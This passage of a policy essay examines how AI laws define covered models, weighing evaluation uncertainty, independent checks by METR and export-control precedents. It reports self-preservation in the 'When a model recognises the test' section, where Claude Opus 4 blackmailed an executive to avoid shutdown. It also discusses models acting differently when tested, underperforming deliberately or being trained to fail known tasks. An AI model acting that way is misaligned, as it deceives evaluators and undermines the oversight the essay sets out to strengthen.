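or about 36 to 56 per cent. The result does not settle whether the law covers the model. If the model succeeded at 460 out of 1,000, the interval would be about 43 to 49 per cent, and the tester could be fairly confident that it was below the limit. About 600 tasks would be enough to separate a score of 46 per cent from a limit of 50.

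A large developer could run the model 600 times without much difficulty. If K3 made 600 attempts and wrote 100 million tokens in each, it would use about 1.2 × 10²² operations, roughly 0.1 per cent of the estimate for its training. Building 600 different tasks is much harder. If testers instead run 100 tasks ten times each, and the model always passes some and always fails the others, the repeats add no information about how it would do on new tasks, and the interval stays at about 36 to 56 per cent. Carro and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat a test as a structured experiment and report this kind of uncertainty with the score.

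The danger of a low score also depends on whether attempts are independent. If they are, a model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt has about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). But a score of 5 per cent could mean that the model always breaks into one network in 20 and never into the others, in which case ten attempts are no better than one. Brown and colleagues' results fall between these extremes. If the DeepSeek model had a 15.9 per cent chance of repairing each fault on every attempt, it would have repaired about 82 per cent of them within ten attempts and practically all within 250. It repaired 56 per cent within 250, so some faults were far harder for it than others. Testers should therefore report results for each task as well as the average, because an attacker can look for the networks on which the model does well.

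A larger sample does not correct errors in the measuring scale. METR rates models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in the human times, some of which METR estimated because no person had finished the task. This widened the uncertainty intervals by 14 per cent. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

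With an error of that size, a model measured at six hours could have a true time horizon of anywhere from 2.6 to 13.8 hours, so the measurement could not settle whether a law with an eight-hour threshold covered it. The rate of progress was much more stable, with the doubling time of horizons changing by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The method is therefore better at showing how fast models are improving than whether a particular model is above or below a threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

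### When a model recognises the test

Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) tested how well models can tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so with an AUC of 0.83, well above chance but below the human score of 0.92.

A model can behave very differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where it discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This does not prove that the belief caused the difference, since whatever led Claude to one conclusion may also have influenced what it did next. Better evidence of a causal link came later that year, when Anthropic suppressed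 the internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test and saw more misconduct in some settings.

These experiments concern how a model chooses to behave, so they matter most for legal definitions of deception or loss of control. Tests of hacking skill are less affected, because a model that thinks the test is only an exercise may still do its best. But a model could also deliberately underperform, and its score would then understate its capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often, and have stronger covert capabilities, than the company believes.

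A statute cannot prevent a model from recognising a test, but it can require the tester to check whether recognition affects the score. The tester could build some tasks from records of real work and run them twice, once with an explicit statement that this is a test and once without. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the higher one should count for a capability trigger. A model cannot succeed at a hard task merely by behaving well because it is being tested, so a high score is stronger evidence of capability than a low score is of its absence. If the scores agree, the tester has learned less, because the model may have recognised the test both times.

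### What METR could confirm about Anthropic's models

Outside reviewers have examined several of Anthropic's safety assessments, and their reports give some idea of what a regulator could establish. In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning aims or conduct that conflict with what their developers intended. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

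The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. That reason will weaken as models become more capable. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

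For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR saw a private version of that section and extensive other non-public data. The review agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Applying a legal trigger means answering the same kind of question, and METR could not give a definite answer even with far more information than most regulators have.

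The accompanying report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions prevent readers from checking METR's judgement. A regulator bound by confidentiality could see such evidence, and a court could hear it in private.

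Some of METR's confidence in earlier models came from evidence gathered after their release, which a regulator deciding before release would not have. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, relied partly on the weeks the model had already spent in public use. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had surveyed a small number of its staff and counted one missing answer as a negative. METR judged this evidence inadequate and said that on this evidence alone it would probably have disagreed. It still accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release.

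### Who declares the result

The classic case of a false declaration in export control is the sale of Japanese milling machines to a Soviet shipyard in Leningrad in the early 1980s. Toshiba Machine made the machines, which could shape ship propellers by moving along nine axes, and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the electronic controllers. CoCom's rules barred the sale of machines that could coordinate more than two axes at once. Toshiba Machine described a two-axis machine on the licence papers, and Kongsberg misdescribed the controllers to match. Officials approved the exports based on those papers.

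The scheme came to light after a former employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to CoCom in 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and at first accepted its denial. American officials later said the machines had helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines, though some Soviet submarines had become quieter before the machines arrived.

The number of axes is an architectural property that any engineer could have checked by looking at the machine, but officials relied on a statement from the company that stood to gain from the sale. A more precise definition would not have helped them. A developer's declaration about a model deserves even less trust, because capability is harder to inspect and a developer can honestly report a low score after making little effort to get a high one.

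Governments have begun to ask for independent checks in areas other than model testing. For example, the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China requires a laboratory to verify each shipment. In model testing, Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold equity in the company they assess.

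*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building which also hosts some of them. METR's willingness to publish disagreements with Anthropic is some evidence of independence, but the point about authority is hard to answer while access depends on the company's consent. A statute could supply the authority by giving evaluators a legal right of access and letting a public body choose them. Social ties are harder to avoid, because few people have the necessary skills and many of them know one another. Similar caution should apply when an AI system marks the answers. Carro and colleagues advise against using a judge from the same model family as the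 model under test, because models tend to score output like their own more highly.

Even an imperfect outside check can reveal mistakes. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and found three of the four incidents. It found the fourth in transcripts missing from that search, while assembling material to share with METR.

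The law also has to specify whether uncertain results count for or against the developer. One option is to cover a model unless the whole 95 per cent interval lies below the limit. With a limit of 50 per cent, the model that scored 46 out of 100 would be covered, as would one that scored 41, but the model that scored 460 out of 1,000 would be exempt. The opposite rule covers a model only if the whole interval lies above the limit, and would exempt a model that scored 59 out of 100. This second rule gives developers a reason to test as little as possible, whereas the first gives them a reason to test more, which they are best able to do. A small company might struggle to pay for 600 tasks, which is a reason for a public body to build and maintain them.

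Putting the burden on the developer does not help if it can choose which results to submit. If the trigger is at least 2 successes in 20 attempts, a model with a true success rate of 20 per cent has only about a 7 per cent chance of scoring 0 or 1 and avoiding the trigger. But a developer that ran the series of 20 attempts ten times would have about an even chance of getting at least one such result, and could submit that one without disclosing the others. The developer should therefore have to register each series with the regulator before running it, and report every result.

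## Keeping the definition up to date

An outdated trigger can put the wrong duties on even a developer that reports every test result honestly. The threshold might have to move, say from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. The measure might need replacing, for instance if training compute stops predicting what models can do because much of their ability comes from the compute they use to answer. Or the legislature might need a different kind of definition, such as a behavioural test instead of a measure of inputs.

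The number in a definition is the easiest part to change. US officials raised the performance limit for computers sold to civilian buyers in China at least four times between July 1999 and March 2002. They took much longer to change the measure itself, replacing MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) only in April 2006, more than eight years after experts had found it unreliable. Most AI laws and bills that allow updates let a regulator change only the number.

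### What the encryption limits left behind

In the 1990s, US export rules limited the strength of encryption that companies could sell abroad. An encryption key is a secret number, and longer keys are harder to work out. For RSA, a widely used method, the limit was 512 bits. Browsers and websites set up secure connections through a protocol called SSL, later TLS, and its designers included weak "export" options to comply with the rules.

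*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) describes what happened to those options. Researchers first broke a 512-bit RSA key in 1999, the United States relaxed its rules in 2000, and the next version of TLS deprecated the export options. The main browsers stopped requesting them, but many servers still accepted them, and the old code stayed in the software that browsers used.

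In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK that exploited this. Suppose a customer connects to a bank through a wireless network that an attacker controls. The browser asks for ordinary encryption, but the attacker alters the request so that the bank's server sends a 512-bit export key. Because of a bug, most mobile browsers and most desktop ones accepted the key. The attacker could break such a key within hours, and many servers reused the same key for days, so the attacker could break it in advance and then impersonate the bank. According to Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015), 26.3 per cent of all servers offering secure web connections accepted export keys at the time of the announcement.

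*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes Logjam, a similar attack from 2015 on Diffie-Hellman, a method whose export version also had a 512-bit limit. Logjam exploited a flaw in the protocol itself, so it did not need a browser bug. In March 2015 the researchers found the export option on about 45,000 of 539,000 popular secure sites (8.4 per cent). More than nine in ten of these sites used one of two prime numbers. After a week of computing for each prime, the researchers could break each connection in about 70 seconds.

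Programmers were responsible for most of this delay. The government relaxed the rules about a year after researchers broke the first 512-bit key, but programmers wrote the bugs and left the old options in place for another 15 years. Still, without the export limit, there would have been no export option to exploit. A limit can therefore do harm long after officials change it, because people have already built products to satisfy it. The risk is lower with a compute trigger, which adds duties without requiring anyone to weaken a product, but higher if a law prescribes a particular safeguard, because developers might build it into their products and never replace it.

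### Reporting to Congress on computer limits

Congress made the computer limits harder to change in the defence authorization act for the 1998 financial year. Under section 1211, which Counsel Stack reproduces, exporters had to notify the government before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, such as China or Russia. Any of five agencies could then require a licence by objecting within ten days. The President could set a new level, but first had to send Congress a report covering three matters:

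- how far computers between the old and new levels were available from other countries;
- all the potential military uses of computers at the new level;
- the effect of those uses on US national security.

Originally, a new notification level could take effect only 180 days after the President reported it to Congress, which was very long for this industry. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) explains that the President reported on 30 August 2000 that the level would rise from 12,500 to 28,000 MTOPS, but the change could not take effect until 26 February 2001. By then officials had already raised the separate licensing limit, which had no waiting period, to 85,000 MTOPS. Congress shortened the wait to 60 days for reports submitted from 30 October 2000.

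The reports did not ensure good decisions. In December 2001 the President justified a limit of 190,000 MTOPS by telling Congress that servers with 32 Intel Itanium chips would be widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies he had listed and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server by May. Officials had relied on what the industry told them. The President's report contained little on military uses and did not discuss how useful the machines would be to China and Russia, which already had experience with fast computers. The limit rose anyway, because the act required a report but not congressional approval.

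The act also fixed the measure, since it allowed the President to set only a new "composite theoretical performance level". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) nevertheless treated a report under the same section as enough to switch to adjusted peak performance. Exporters had little reason to challenge this in court, because the new measure freed many of their products from control. A developer that a new measure brought under an AI law for the first time would have a much stronger reason to sue.

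Officials also had to convert their other limits to the new measure. For several limits, they found a chip with a CTP rating close to the old limit, calculated its adjusted peak performance and rounded up. For example, a limit of 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of Intel's 386 chip, became 0.00001 weighted teraflops. This kept the new limits close to the old ones but also carried over any mistakes.

### Who can change an AI definition

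Among the AI laws in force, the EU AI Act gives a regulator the most power to update its definition. The European Commission can change the threshold of 10²⁵ operations through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers granted by the EU's legislators. It can also supplement the benchmarks and indicators, as *Legal Considerations* notes, and update the criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission can therefore add a measure, though it is less clear that it could drop training compute altogether. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block a delegated act by objecting within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

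Under California's SB 53, only the legislature can change the definitions. The state's Department of Technology must review them every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027, and can recommend a new number, measure or kind of definition.

The final version of SB 1047 would have let a state agency set new compute thresholds from 2027, with the original ones applying until it did. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, say that the bill had no updating mechanism apart from an inflation adjustment. The bill's text does not support this, although the agency could not have replaced compute with another measure or removed the $100 million cost floor.

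| Law or bill | Who can change the number | Who can change the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 US act on computer exports | President, after reporting to Congress | Congress, on the act's wording |
| EU AI Act | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Commission can add measures |
| California SB 53 | Legislature | Legislature |
| California SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | State agency, for compute only | Legislature |
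| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Responsible official, upwards only | Congress |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Department of Commerce | Department of Commerce |

The July FRONTIER Act allows changes only in the less useful direction, since better training methods call for a lower limit.

A federal agency with the power to change a definition usually has to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to them and publish a final rule. It must then normally wait 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. If the rule has large economic effects, a White House office also reviews it, which typically adds several months. Export control officials can move faster because the notice-and-comment requirement does not apply to military or foreign affairs functions. The Bureau of Export Administration issued its October 2000 limits without a formal comment period.

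A domestic AI regulator could not rely on that exemption. It could skip some steps for "good cause", such as an emergency, but a court might reject that justification. Congress could avoid this uncertainty by setting a shorter procedure or a deadline in the AI law.

### Loper Bright and the power to change the measure

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a doctrine under which federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Courts now decide for themselves what such a statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

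*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute over the term "small electric motor". In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the term covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to count as small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's definition reasonable, so it upheld the definition. If the case arose today, the court would probably choose the definition it thought fitted the statute better, and the department could lose.

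An agency is in a much stronger position if Congress has expressly told it to define the term, but it can change only what the statute lets it change. Suppose a statute covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lets an agency adjust that figure. If a company used only 10²⁴ operations to distill a model that could take over hospital networks, the agency could lower the threshold far enough to cover that model, but it could not add a test of hacking ability.

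Executive Order 14110 used broader wording. It told the Department of Commerce to define and regularly update "the set of technical conditions" for the models it covered. A statute could give an agency similar freedom while stating what the freedom is for:

> The Secretary may by rule change the limit in this section, replace the quantity or test to which it applies, or adopt a different kind of test, if the change is necessary to cover models that materially increase the risk of a major cyberattack or to exclude models that do not.

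Arnold and Bernardo recommend purpose clauses of this kind because legislators fear that an agency might use a law about extreme risks to regulate ordinary chatbots. A stated purpose also helps satisfy the constitutional rule that Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under that rule only twice, both in 1935, but some lawyers expect the Court to make it stricter. Under the separate major questions doctrine, courts may demand especially clear authority for rules of great economic or political importance. A power to change the kind of definition is therefore easier to challenge than a power to change the number.

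### Limits that update themselves

A legislature could try to avoid these procedures by writing a limit that changes automatically. In 2000, GAO recorded several such proposals for computers.

One proposal, from Sandia National Laboratories, would have tied the limit to sales. Every six months, the Commerce Department would have identified which American processors had recently entered mass production and set the limit at a multiple of the performance of one of them. Manufacturers would first have had to sell perhaps 100 or 500 machines in the United States to show that the product was an ordinary commercial one. Critics doubted that the sales data would be reliable or that the government could keep up with the market.

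The AI equivalent would be a limit based on the best model that people can freely download, provided enough of them have downloaded it. Download counts would be even less reliable than computer sales, because a developer could inflate them with an automated program at almost no cost.

The United States has used market status more simply in its encryption controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Key Length* shows that these controls still begin above 56 bits for symmetric keys, which both parties share, and above 512 bits for methods such as RSA. Officials kept these low limits but relaxed the rules for widely sold products. In June 2002, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002) extended its mass-market category to products with symmetric keys longer than 64 bits. An AI law could likewise keep its limit and reduce the duties on models that have become common.

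Another proposal was to require a licence for any computer powerful enough to make the Top 500, a public list of the world's fastest computers, or to meet a higher cutoff such as the top 100. The list's compilers update it twice a year, and supporters said one or two new chips would not suddenly change the limit. An AI law could similarly cover any model that would rank among the top 20 on a public leaderboard. But a developer that released 15 versions of its best model could fill most of those places and push a rival's dangerous model out of the law's scope.

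The Top 500 ranks computers by their results on the Linpack benchmark, which Commerce's advisers had also considered as a measure in its own right. Officials would still have had to raise a fixed Linpack score as computers improved. Some in the industry expected designers to get round it, which would have meant making a computer that was slow on Linpack but fast on the customer's work.

The AI equivalent of a Linpack limit is a pass mark on a named test. This might be easier to evade, since a developer could train a model to fail the known tasks while keeping the underlying skill. Testers can make this harder by keeping the tasks private and replacing them regularly, using a reference model to reset the pass mark each time.

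### Whether danger falls when a capability becomes common

A US official told GAO that the sales-based limit was flawed because it did not rest on national security interests. A fast computer is just as useful for designing weapons after thousands of people have bought one. Availability is still a good reason to end an export control, because the control is meant to keep a product from certain buyers and achieves little if they can easily get the same thing elsewhere.

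The argument is weaker for AI laws, because many of the duties they impose do not depend on keeping a capability scarce. Now that Kimi K3's weights are public, requiring another company to guard a model of similar ability would do little to stop a capable criminal gang. But that company could still report incidents or cut off a customer who was attacking a hospital. These duties may become more valuable as the capability spreads, because more people will be able to misuse it.

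A limit that follows the market could also remove these duties quickly. Suppose a law covered any model that got at least twice as far through the 32-step simulated attack, on average, as the best open-weight model. In June 2026 the best open-weight model reached step 11, so the limit would have been 22 steps. K3 reached step 17 in July, which would have raised the limit to 34, more steps than the attack contains. The leading US models, at 28.5 steps, would have gone from covered to exempt without becoming less capable.

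The definition could also depend on what regulators know about a model. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires companies to go through a federal process before making a "new" chemical, meaning one not on an official inventory. *Legal Considerations* suggests that an AI law could similarly cover unfamiliar models and stop covering them once regulators understood their abilities and risks. This would suit a duty to investigate a model but not a duty to keep safeguards on it, because regulators may understand a model well and know that it is dangerous.

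If the concern is attacks on hospitals, a better approach is to keep the pass mark and update the simulated network. A public body could survey hospitals' defences every year and rebuild the simulation to match the weaker ones. If hospitals fixed the flaws that models exploit, fewer models would pass, so the law would cover fewer. The law would still cover models that had become common if hospitals remained vulnerable to them. The regulator would need the power to change the test as well as the pass mark, and money for the annual survey.
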